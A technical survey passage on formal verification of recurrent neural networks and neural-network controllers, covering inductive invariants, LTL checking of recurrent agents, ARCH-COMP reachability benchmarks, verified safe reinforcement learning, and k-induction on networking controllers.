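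The two smallest networks account for half of the proofs. With eight memory units in one layer, the tool proved only 5 of 25 properties at three steps and 2 of 25 at four or more. Eight is very few for a recurrent network, so the overall 67% is a poor guide to how the method would do on a larger one.

To compare RnnVerify with RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, Jacoby and colleagues trained a smaller network with a single hidden layer, because RNSVerify could not handle the others. Both tools proved every property on it, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. At 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

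### From a growing bound to a fixed one

A proof for 180 steps is still a bounded proof. The invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds at every step of the toy network, but the bound grows without limit, so it can't prove that the output stays below one forever. No invariant could prove this for the toy network, because the memory grows by 3 at each step if the input is always 3.

If the network instead keeps only half of its memory at each step, so that m' = ReLU(0.5·m + x), the fixed bound m ≤ 6 is inductive, because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6. The initial memory also satisfies this bound, so the output never exceeds 6, and a verifier could confirm this with one query. An input of 3 at every step gives the outputs 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, which approach 6 but never reach it.

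RnnVerify's template does not include the fixed bound m ≤ 6, because every line of the form α(t − 1) is 0 at t = 1. The smallest inductive slope is still 3, since the first step can take the memory from 0 to 3. With this slope, the bound on the output rises from 31.5 at step 20 to 271.5 at step 180. Jacoby and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments, where the bounds loosened with time but the neurons' values typically didn't grow much. A template with a constant term, m ≤ β + α(t − 1), would include the fixed bound, with β = 6 and α = 0.

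If the network instead doubles its memory, so that m' = ReLU(2m + x), the linear template fails after two steps. At t = 2 it allows a memory of α, so the next value can be 2α + 3. This exceeds the template's limit of 2α at t = 3, whatever the value of α.

For a layer with many units, a fixed box is inductive if the recurrent weights are small enough. Suppose the absolute values of the weights from the memory into each unit sum to at most s, with s below 1, and the current input and offset together contribute at most c. Then a box that extends c/(1 − s) on either side of zero is inductive. With s = 0.5 and c = 3, this again gives 6. Training does not normally keep the weights this small, but some networks are designed to contract, which rules out unlimited growth.

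### Longer sequences and tighter sets

Much of the later work improves the bounded guarantee. Some methods step through time and compute, at each step, a set that contains every possible hidden state. They describe these sets with linear bounds, polyhedra or star sets (another way of representing regions with flat faces). The sets need not change linearly over time, so they can be tighter than RnnVerify's bounds, but each proof covers a fixed number of steps.

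Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the error that builds up in such sets. A ReLU causes no error if its weighted sum is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, because the ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If the sum could have either sign, the method must over-approximate the ReLU, and the resulting error carries into every later step. Lin and Hong therefore split the range of such a neuron's sum at zero and verify the two halves separately.

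In the paper's example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its best competitor at most 0.21, so these bounds don't prove that the correct class wins. Splitting one neuron creates two cases, with bounds of 0.23 and 0.19 in one and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds in both. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the method splits only the neurons it estimates affect the result most.

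Splitting helps less as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong tested networks with 128 ReLU units on images cut into sequences, at the first perturbation size for which the plain bounds failed. Splitting produced a proof for 25 of 50 images with 8 steps, but for only 4 with 32 steps. Their longest sequences had 45 steps. The method is sound but incomplete, so a failed attempt does not show whether the network is robust.

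Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the reachable states exactly, without unrolling the network. They describe these states with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous variables with variables that can only be −1 or 1, so that one expression can represent many separate pieces. Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds one two-valued variable. To limit the number of these variables, the user can choose to treat only the most important ReLUs exactly and over-approximate the rest.

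The main example is a pair of carts joined by springs. One recurrent network with 4 memory units represents the carts, and another with 8 represents the controller. The number of uncertain ReLUs rises from 3 at the second step to 9 at the fifth, where the example ends. The method makes no copies of the network, but the description of the set still grows with time, and the safety result covers only the chosen number of steps.

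Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace exact proof with a probabilistic estimate. They object that boxes around the hidden state include combinations of values that no real history produces. They also note that precise invariants are hard to compute for nonlinear networks and that inferred ones often give conservative results. Their method runs a trained network to collect hidden states and trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then estimates, with an error margin and a confidence level, what share of the feasible states leads to an unwanted action for a given observation. This makes it possible to compare networks that an exact method would only label unsafe, but even an estimate of zero unwanted actions does not rule out a rare state that leads to one.

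### Proofs for sequences of any length

A fixed-point analysis can give a guarantee that holds for any number of time steps. It starts from the initial hidden state and repeatedly adds an over-approximation of the possible next states until a further step adds nothing. The final set is an inductive invariant that does not depend on the time step t. Jacoby and colleagues mention a 2020 paper by Zhang, Shinn and others that computes invariants in this way for networks trained on cognitive tasks, using polytopes (bounded polyhedra).

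The analysis may never stop by itself. For the network that keeps half of its memory, it gives the upper bounds 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, which approach 6 but never reach it. Program analysers deal with this by jumping to a larger set, a technique called widening. A jump to 7 would work here, because 0.5·7 + 3 = 6.5, which is less than 7. But widening doesn't help if the template contains no suitable set, as with boxes for the rotating system.

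Another approach checks a surrogate automaton, a finite-state machine that stands in for the network. One way to build it is to divide the range of each memory unit into cells and add a transition from one cell to another whenever some memory value in the first and some permitted input lead to the second. The network that keeps half of its memory needs only three cells, from 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, because no transition leads out of them. A program can explore all three states, and the result covers sequences of every length. The reachable cells of such an automaton together form an inductive invariant.

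The number of cells is the main obstacle. With three cells per unit, there are 6,561 combinations for 8 units and about 10⁶¹ for 128. Marzari and Marchesini make the same criticism of a 2021 method by Carr and others that extracts automata from recurrent networks. They say the computation this method needs grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which restricts it to small networks.

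An automaton built from examples of the network's behaviour can be much smaller, but a proof about it applies to the network only if the automaton includes everything the network can do. No algorithm can check this for every network. If the automaton accepts no sequences, the check amounts to deciding whether the network accepts any, which is undecidable for recurrent networks, as Bollig's lecture notes discuss. An unchecked automaton is still useful for finding errors, since one can run any suspicious sequence through the network.

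Researchers have also continued to seek unbounded guarantees for recurrent agents that act on an environment. Hosseini and Lomuscio give a sound algorithm for such agents in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) includes a procedure based on inductive invariants.

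## Proving that an agent with memory stays safe forever

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, unlike the answers of the speaker-recognition networks, so a proof has to cover the agent and its environment together. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti attempt this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* for recurrent policies, which are recurrent networks that choose an agent's actions. Their test cases are a balancing pole, a pendulum, a moon lander and a group of moving agents. These come from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two libraries of standard environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards).

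### One state for agent and environment

Let x be the state of the environment and h the hidden state of the network. At each step, the network combines an observation of x with h to produce a new hidden state and an action, and the environment moves to a new x. If the environment is non-deterministic, for example because of wind, several new states are possible. Neither x nor h alone is enough to determine what can happen next. For example, two carts in the same position can receive opposite pushes if their networks have different hidden states. The states of the transition system are therefore pairs (x, h), and an inductive invariant is a set of such pairs.

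A set of pairs also records which actions go with which positions. The earlier single-agent method of Hosseini and Lomuscio loses this information. To prove that a condition C always holds, it collects every action the agent could take while C holds, then checks that each of these actions keeps the environment inside C from every state in C. Suppose the environment follows x' = x + a, the controller chooses a = −x/2, and C is the interval [−4, 4]. Then x' = x/2, so no step leaves C. But the collected actions are all the numbers from −2 to 2, and the check combines the action 2, which the controller only takes at x = −4, with the state x = 4. This gives x' = 6, which is outside C, so the proof fails.

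Both methods need a piecewise-linear model of the environment. The motion of the pole and the pendulum involves trigonometric functions, which Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti replace with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximate motion holds for the original equations only if the bounds also allow for the approximation error.

### Bounded paths, lassos and invariants

The specifications are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for claims about infinite runs. Its main operators are "always φ", "eventually φ" and "ψ until φ", which can be nested, as in "always eventually φ". The earlier method accepted only three forms: C holds after k steps, one condition holds until another within k steps, and C always holds.

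The tool has three procedures because no single one can settle every kind of claim. Checking all paths up to k steps proves "eventually φ" if every path reaches φ within k steps, and refutes "always φ" if any path violates φ. A lasso search disproves "eventually φ" by finding a path that returns to an earlier state without ever reaching φ, since the system can repeat that cycle forever. An inductive invariant proves "always φ" if every state in it satisfies φ, and proves that φ never happens if no state in it does.

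| Procedure | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso search | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariants | yes | no | no | yes |

The entries for "until" are the same as for "eventually", except that a finite path can also refute "until" by violating ψ before φ happens. A "yes" means the procedure works for some systems. The general problem is undecidable, so any of the three may return "unknown".

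For x' = −x, the path 3, −3, 3 is a lasso and disproves the claim that |x| eventually falls below 1. For x' = x/2 with a start in [3, 4], the claim that x eventually reaches 0 is also false, but a lasso search finds no counterexample because no path repeats a state. The invariant 0 < x ≤ 4 disproves this claim because it excludes 0.

The lasso algorithm, as printed, can report a lasso that doesn't exist, because it compares sets of states instead of following single paths. For each step it computes the states that are possible if φ has not yet happened, and it reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two different steps overlap, even if the overlap comes from two separate paths. If x' = x/2 and the start is anywhere in [1, 4], the state 2 is possible at the beginning and also one step later, on the path from 4, but no path visits it twice. The algorithm would therefore reject the true claim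 that x eventually falls below 0.1. The comparison is correct for a deterministic system with one initial state. Otherwise the solver has to encode a whole path and require two of its states to be equal.

### Searching from below and from above

The tool looks for invariants in two ways. The minimal search is a fixed-point analysis like the one for recurrent networks. It starts with the initial states and adds successors until no new states appear. Every invariant must contain all these states, so the result is the smallest invariant. The search doesn't use a template, which helps with the rotating system, where no box works. After one step, the starting square has turned by 45° and shrunk to 95% of its size. After two steps, it has turned by 90° and lies inside the original square, so the search stops. The invariant is the union of the first two squares, an eight-pointed star whose coordinates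 never exceed 1.35, below the limit of 1.5.

The maximal search starts with all states, whether or not the system can reach them, and repeatedly applies the step to the whole set. After t applications, only states with a history of at least t steps remain. The search succeeds when all of these satisfy the property. The remaining set may not include the initial states, so the tool adds the states from the first few steps and checks them separately.

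Suppose the system x' = x/2 on [−8, 8] starts in [3, 4], and the property to prove is |x| ≤ 4. One step maps [−8, 8] to [−4, 4], where the property holds, so the maximal search succeeds immediately. The minimal search produces [3, 4], [1.5, 2], [0.75, 1] and so on, and never ends because each interval is new.

For x' = −x with the same start and property, the minimal search succeeds instead. It finds [3, 4] and [−4, −3], and the next step leads back to [3, 4]. The maximal search makes no progress, because the image of [−8, 8] is again [−8, 8].

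Both searches fail when the two systems run side by side, as x' = x/2 and y' = −y, because the x-intervals are always new and the range of y never shrinks. The property |x| ≤ 4, |y| ≤ 4 is already inductive, though, and a single query would prove it. Hosseini and Lomuscio's earlier method uses the property itself as its candidate, so it suits cases like this one but fails on the rotating system, where the property is not inductive. A practical tool should try all three candidates.

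### Computing the sets

Both searches need the image of a set under one step of network and environment. The tool first tries bound propagation through time, which carries lower and upper bounds through each layer and then into the next step. This is fast, but it over-approximates. If it gives no answer, the tool uses a mixed-integer program, which is exact for the piecewise-linear system. For a ReLU whose weighted sum z lies between −M and M, the program has a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and the conditions

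y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ z + M·(1 − δ),  y ≤ M·δ.

With δ = 1 these force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0.

The recursive encoding comes from the earlier method. It defines the possible hidden values at step t from those at step t − 1 and the new input, so it needs fewer variables than unrolling. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti add adaptive splitting, which divides hard problems into smaller ones.

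Over-approximated sets are sound for proving an invariant, but not for finding a lasso. For x' = x/2 starting from [3, 4], the true sets for the first two steps are [3, 4] and [1.5, 2]. A loose upper bound of 3.1 on the second set would make the two overlap and suggest a cycle that doesn't exist. The tool therefore searches for lassos only with the exact encoding.

### What the tool proved

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The property requires that the cart always stay within 1 unit of the centre and that the pole's angle never exceed a limit, set at 4.5°, 6°, 9° or 18°. The searches could go up to nine steps deep, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

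For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved all four versions in 5 to 12 seconds each. It showed in under 3 seconds each that a policy with one layer of 16 units failed all four. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, it proved the 4.5° limit in 41 seconds but timed out at 6° and 18°. The 4.5° proof also covers those two limits, since a pole that never leans more than 4.5° stays within both.

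Three of the four proofs for the two-layer policy came from the maximal search at a depth of one step, which is hard to reconcile with the stated property. The environment allows positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, and a cart at rest 4 units away is still about 4 units away one step later, so the states that remain after one step cannot all be within 1 unit. The search presumably started from a smaller set, in which case the proofs hold for all time only if the system can't leave that set.

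The pendulum task tests an "eventually" property, which requires the free end to come close to the top at some point, starting from an uncertain position. Searches went up to 20 steps and took 32 to 183 seconds for a policy with 10 units and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, three of four searches timed out. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. Any refutation on this task also depends on the implementation looking for lassos within a single path, because the pendulum has many possible starting positions.

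For Lunar Lander the properties are bounded, so the three generations of methods can be compared. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the question is whether the lander's tilt is below a limit after a given number of steps. With a limit of 9°, the times in seconds were:

| Steps | Unrolling (Akintunde and colleagues) | Recursive encoding (Hosseini and Lomuscio) | With bound propagation and splitting |
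|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 7 | timeout | 159.9 | 99.2 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The recursive encoding accounts for most of the gain over unrolling. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti describe the further improvement at larger numbers of steps as roughly tenfold, but at ten steps it is about fourfold.

In the last environment, Simple Spread, two or four agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Here too the tool checked only bounded properties, over at most nine steps, and its running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The unbounded proofs therefore cover only Cart Pole, with at most 32 memory units.

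### An estimate where a proof is out of reach

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists recurrent policies among the field's open challenges. According to the survey, earlier work either turns the network into a finite-state machine or assumes that the environment's dynamics are known. Marzari and Marchesini's probabilistic method needs only recorded runs of the agent. It estimates what share of the feasible hidden states leads to an unwanted action in a given situation.

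Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and Marchesini therefore draw random hidden states, keep those that their classifier accepts as feasible, and run the policy on each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples. To be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

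N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is about 10,400 samples. The method scales because this number doesn't depend on the size of the network, but halving the error takes four times as many samples. The classifier's own error adds to this error.

The main test is a grid in which an agent sees only the neighbouring cells and must avoid obstacles. Marzari and Marchesini compared their estimates, each from a million samples, with an exact computation that used the same classifier:

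| Grid | Memory units | Exact computation | Sampling without the classifier | Sampling with the classifier | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% (216 s) | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | timeout (45 min) | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% |

Once the classifier was trained, each estimate took less than 0.03 seconds. The method also handled two agents, each with up to 32 memory units, that push a box together. It estimated a violation share of 1.73% for the largest version.

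Without the classifier, infeasible hidden states raise the apparent violation share on the smallest grid from about 1.4% to almost 24%.

The guarantee holds with 99% confidence, but on the largest grid the error margin exceeds the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. The guarantee also relies on the classifier, whose error rate Marzari and Marchesini measured on held-out data. If the classifier is wrong more often on randomly drawn states, or if training never produced some kinds of history, the real error can be larger than the stated margin. The result is a share of hidden states, and an agent in use may encounter some of these states far more often than others, so the share can't be treated as a collision rate or multiplied over many steps to estimate the risk of a long run.

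## Step-by-step reachability in the ARCH-COMP competition

A feedforward controller has no hidden state, so a proof about it only has to track the plant. Even so, most tools for such controllers prove safety only up to a fixed horizon. Their developers compare them every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in verifying systems that combine software with physical motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural controllers, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks.

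### From one control period to the next

In most of the benchmarks, differential equations describe the plant. The network reads the plant's state at regular intervals, and its command stays in force until the next reading. The tools start from a box of initial states and repeat three operations for each control period:

1. They bound the commands that the network can give for the states in the current set.
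2. They follow the plant's equations for one period under those commands, which gives a set that contains every state the plant can pass through.
3. They compare this set with the property and use the states possible at the end of the period as the next starting set.

Every set is an over-approximation. If none of them contains a bad state, the property holds up to the horizon.

One benchmark is adaptive cruise control. The plant has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of a car and of the vehicle ahead. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and sets the car's acceleration ten times a second. The gap between the two vehicles is initially between 79 and 100 metres, and the vehicle ahead brakes. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The horizon is 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

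The quadrotor benchmark is harder. The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has 12 state variables. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons controls it, again ten times a second. Each component of the quadrotor's position and velocity can start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4. The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until 5 seconds have passed.

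The table gives the time in seconds for each proof in 2026. The numbers of steps follow from the horizons and control periods.

| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
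| Same robot, training on sets | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Pole on a cart | about 500 | 227.2, smaller start set | no proof | no proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise control property in 0.12 seconds, but for a different system, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of at intervals. This difference changes the result on a pendulum benchmark, where the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a run that violates it.

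The competition also includes unsafe systems. In the airplane benchmark, a run from one corner of the starting box leaves the safe region within seven control periods. Checking a fixed horizon is enough here because a single unsafe run refutes the property.

### Why the sets grow

The error builds up, for example, in the system that rotates the plane by 45° and shrinks it by a factor of 0.95, for which no box is inductive. If a tool stores every set as an upright box, then at each step it rotates the whole box, including the corners that no run can reach, and encloses the result in a larger upright box. The half-width therefore grows by a factor of 1.34 at each step.

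After ten steps, the computed half-width is about 19, while the true set is an upright square again with a half-width of 0.60. After 100 steps, the computed half-width is about 7 trillion and the true one is about 0.006. This overestimation is called the wrapping effect, and it makes the proof that both coordinates stay within 1.5 fail at the second step.

More generally, suppose each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by r. After n steps the total is

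e·(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds e/(1 − r), however long the run. If r is 1.34, the total more than doubles every three steps. r depends on both the system and the shape of the sets. For the rotating system, r is 1.34 with boxes and 0.95 with discs.

The network adds its own errors because its activation functions are nonlinear and the tools replace them with simpler bounds. A tool that keeps only the range of possible commands also loses the information about which command belongs to which state, as in the failed proof for x' = x + a in the previous section.

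### Better shapes and smaller pieces

One remedy is a zonotope, a set of the form

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ determine the shape. A linear step multiplies c and every gᵢ by the same matrix, so it causes no error. For the rotating system, zonotopes give the exact half-width of 0.60 after ten steps.

Approximating a ReLU does introduce error. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, a tool can replace the output by z/2 + 1/4 + a/4, where a is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. This covers every true output but also allows −0.5, which a ReLU never produces. Each such neuron adds a coefficient in each control period. The quadrotor's 192 hidden neurons could add 9,600 over 50 periods, so tools merge coefficients, which saves time but adds some error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which coefficients can also be multiplied together,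 so the sets can have curved boundaries.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model represents each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval for the remaining error. Because all the polynomials use the same starting values, the model preserves the relations between the state variables. A polynomial of degree 5 in 12 variables has up to 6,188 terms, so JuliaReach used only linear terms in the starting values and higher powers only for time.

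Splitting the start set into smaller boxes also helps, because a smaller box causes less error. But the number of boxes can grow very fast with the horizon. Proving the bound of 1.5 on the rotating system with upright boxes requires a grid of 22 × 22 = 484 boxes for ten steps and 322 × 322, or about 104,000, for twenty. Every further dimension that needs splitting multiplies the number again.

CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's start set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, even though it processed them in parallel. CORA took 33 seconds on the same benchmark. JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full start set, but it succeeded with a box one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain directions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

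### How the horizons compare with a few hundred steps

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write that proofs by such tools cover finite horizons, "rarely exceeding a few hundred time steps". The competition supports this. Eleven of its 12 benchmarks have horizons of 10 to 50 control steps, well below a few hundred.

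The exception is the pole on a cart, whose controller has a latency of 0.02 seconds. If that is also the control period, the 10-second horizon contains 500 steps. Only CORA proved this property, and only after reducing the start set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the reachable sets that the tools compute too loose.

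The benchmarks set the horizons, so the horizons don't directly measure what the tools can do. A tool that proves the cruise control property in half a second might be able to verify many more steps. On the docking benchmark, however, no tool reached 40 steps from the full start set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. That can't be the only cause, because CORA's computed set "explodes over time" while the simulated runs look stable, and JuliaReach proved the same condition in 7 seconds after halving the range of starting velocities.

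The tools made little progress between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and included a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same properties as the year before. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. In both years the largest networks had no more than about a thousand neurons.

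### When a bounded computation proves safety for all time

A finite computation can still prove a property for unbounded time, as in the minimal search for recurrent agents. If the set computed for one control instant lies entirely inside the set for an earlier one, the union of the sets for all instants before the later one is an inductive invariant. If those sets and the sets between control instants are all safe, the property holds forever.

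The rotating system passes this test after two steps with zonotopes but never passes it with boxes, because each box is larger than the one before. Precision therefore affects how many steps a tool can cover and may also determine whether it needs to continue.

The test requires a system whose states return to a region they have already occupied. The cruise control benchmark doesn't meet this requirement because both cars keep moving forward and the lead car keeps braking. The lead car's speed would reach zero after about 16 seconds, and the equations would then make it reverse. A quadrotor that settles into a hover is a better candidate, as long as its horizontal position settles too. All 12 benchmarks specify a finite horizon, so none of them requires this test.

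### Searching backwards from a collision

A search can also run backward, starting with the set of bad states and repeatedly adding every state that can enter the set in one step. If it stops finding new states and none of those found is an initial state, the system is safe for all time. The remaining states form an inductive invariant, because a state that cannot reach a bad one has no successor that can.

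For the rotating system, the second backward step adds nothing, which leaves the octagon that k-induction found with k = 2. The search never ends for the doubling system, for the same reason that k-induction fails on it.

The difficulty with a neural controller is finding which states make the network output a particular command. This is easier if there are only a few commands, because one can take each command in turn, run the plant backwards under it, and keep only the states in which the network outputs that command.

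Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied this idea to aircraft in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or do nothing. An early design stored its advice in a very large table, which researchers had proposed compressing into a set of neural networks. Many verification papers had checked properties of these networks in isolation, but such checks don't show whether two aircraft collide.

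Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advice, so they could run the network once per cell instead of bounding its output over a set. They searched backwards from the collision states and tested each possible collision they found on the original system, without rounding. If the collision did not occur there, they made the grid finer. They eventually found collisions in the original system.

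They had made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. The collisions are therefore strong evidence against the compressed networks. A successful proof would have been less conclusive, because it would have covered only encounters that meet those assumptions and a controller that actually rounds its inputs.

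### Training for a longer verified horizon

The two obstacle-avoiding robots in the table have networks of the same size, but CORA took 412 seconds to verify one and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, which was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, go further and train a controller so that a verifier can prove it safe for K steps.

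Their training first aims for one verified step, then two, and so on up to K. At each stage a verifier computes a box of possible states, and the training penalises any overlap with the unsafe region. If the controller has to keep a coordinate out of the interval from a to b, and the computed bounds are l and u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0).

It is zero if the bounds lie entirely on one side of the interval. The method also keeps a list of regions that came close to danger at earlier steps, so that progress at step 30 doesn't undo the proof for step 10. If one controller can't be verified for the whole start set, the method trains more controllers for the remaining parts.

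The longest horizon for which a verifier could prove safety from every starting state increased on all five tasks:

| Task | Best of five earlier methods | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 steps | 80 steps |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 13 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in space, fixed obstacles | 4 | 15 |

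The plants in these tasks are themselves ReLU networks that approximate the real motion, so the proofs don't account for the approximation error. On lane following, the safer controller earned a reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best earlier method. On the other tasks the rewards were similar.

Wu and colleagues chose a finite horizon because they consider invariants extremely hard to use beyond the simplest systems. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee is weaker. They also ran each task from ten million random starting points for 500 steps and saw no violation. If the samples are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one start in three million is unsafe over 500 steps, though rare unsafe starts could remain.

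## k-induction on networking and aerospace controllers

k-induction also unrolls the loop, but a few steps can be enough for a conclusion about runs of any length. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to three controllers for computer networks with a tool called whiRL 2.0. These controllers suit the method because their neural networks have only 20 to 384 neurons. Each input also has a clear meaning, such as a delay or a download time, so a user can write down what the controller ought to do.

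### Three controllers

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If it sends too fast, packets queue up or get lost. For each of its last ten rate changes, Aurora receives three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether delays are growing
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay divided by the smallest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive

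These 30 inputs feed one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it and zero leaves it unchanged.

Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four-second chunk of a video. Its 25 inputs are the resolution of the last chunk, the seconds of unwatched video in the buffer, the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each of six resolutions, and the number of chunks left. It outputs a probability for each resolution.

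DeepRM schedules jobs on a cluster with 10 processors and 10 units of memory. Its inputs describe the resources in use, a queue of five jobs and the number of jobs waiting behind the queue. Its six outputs are the probabilities of starting each queued job and of waiting.

### How the environment enters the proof

whiRL 2.0 builds on an earlier tool, whiRL, which Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, describe. Both treat the controller's input as the state of the transition system. For Aurora, the next state consists of the old readings shifted by one place, with the oldest dropped and a new one added. The new reading can take any value in the range that the property allows. The model contains no routers, cables or competing senders, so it includes sequences of readings that no real network would produce. It is therefore an over-approximation, as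 Eliyahu and colleagues point out, and a violation in it may be spurious.

The model can't be too loose, however. Suppose a controller sees an older reading a and a newer reading b, both between 0 and 1, and raises its rate whenever

y = b − a + 0.6

is positive. The readings (1, 0) give y = −0.4, so the controller does not always raise the rate at once. For it to fail twice in a row on the readings r₁, r₂ and r₃, both r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₃ must be at least 0.6. Then r₁ − r₃ is at least 1.2, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. The controller therefore raises its rate at least once in any two steps. If the model left out the shift, the verifier could present (1, 0) at every step, and no number of steps would give a proof.

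### Turning k copies into one query

whiRL places k copies of the controller side by side and gives them to a network verifier as a single network with k times as many inputs and outputs. The input condition P states that each copy's input is a possible successor of the previous copy's input. If the environment reacts to the controller's action, P also has to mention the outputs, which verifiers such as Marabou allow. The output condition Q describes the violation.

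For a liveness property, let G(x) mean that x is a good state, for example one in which Aurora raises its rate. The tool asks whether there are states x₁, …, xₖ such that

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

The sequence can start in any state. UNSAT means that no k consecutive states are all bad, so every run reaches a good state at least once every k steps. This is stronger than liveness, which sets no time limit, and some liveness properties hold even though no such k exists. For example, a counter that starts at any whole number and goes down by one each step eventually reaches zero, but no k is large enough for every starting value.

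The tool alternates between this query and a search for a real violation from an initial state. If neither settles the property, it adds another copy and tries again until it runs out of time.

The shift also makes the queries smaller. Five consecutive Aurora inputs contain 150 numbers, but only 42 are independent because neighbouring inputs share nine of their ten readings. But the five copies of the network still have 240 hidden neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of 2ᵏⁿ for k copies of a network with n neurons, compared with 2ⁿ for a single copy.

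### What the tools proved and refuted

The table combines the results of whiRL 2.0 with those of the earlier tool, which could refute properties but prove them only for short runs or single decisions.

| Controller | Property | Result | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | proved | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora | Poor conditions: eventually lower the rate | proved | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
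| Aurora | Excellent conditions: never lower the rate | refuted by the earlier tool | – | – |
| Pensieve | Good downloads: move to a higher resolution | refuted by the earlier tool | – | – |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: avoid the highest resolution | proved for selected histories | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Free resources, small jobs: waiting is never the top choice | proved | – | a few seconds |
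| DeepRM | No free resources: waiting is the top choice | refuted for small and large jobs | – | a few seconds |

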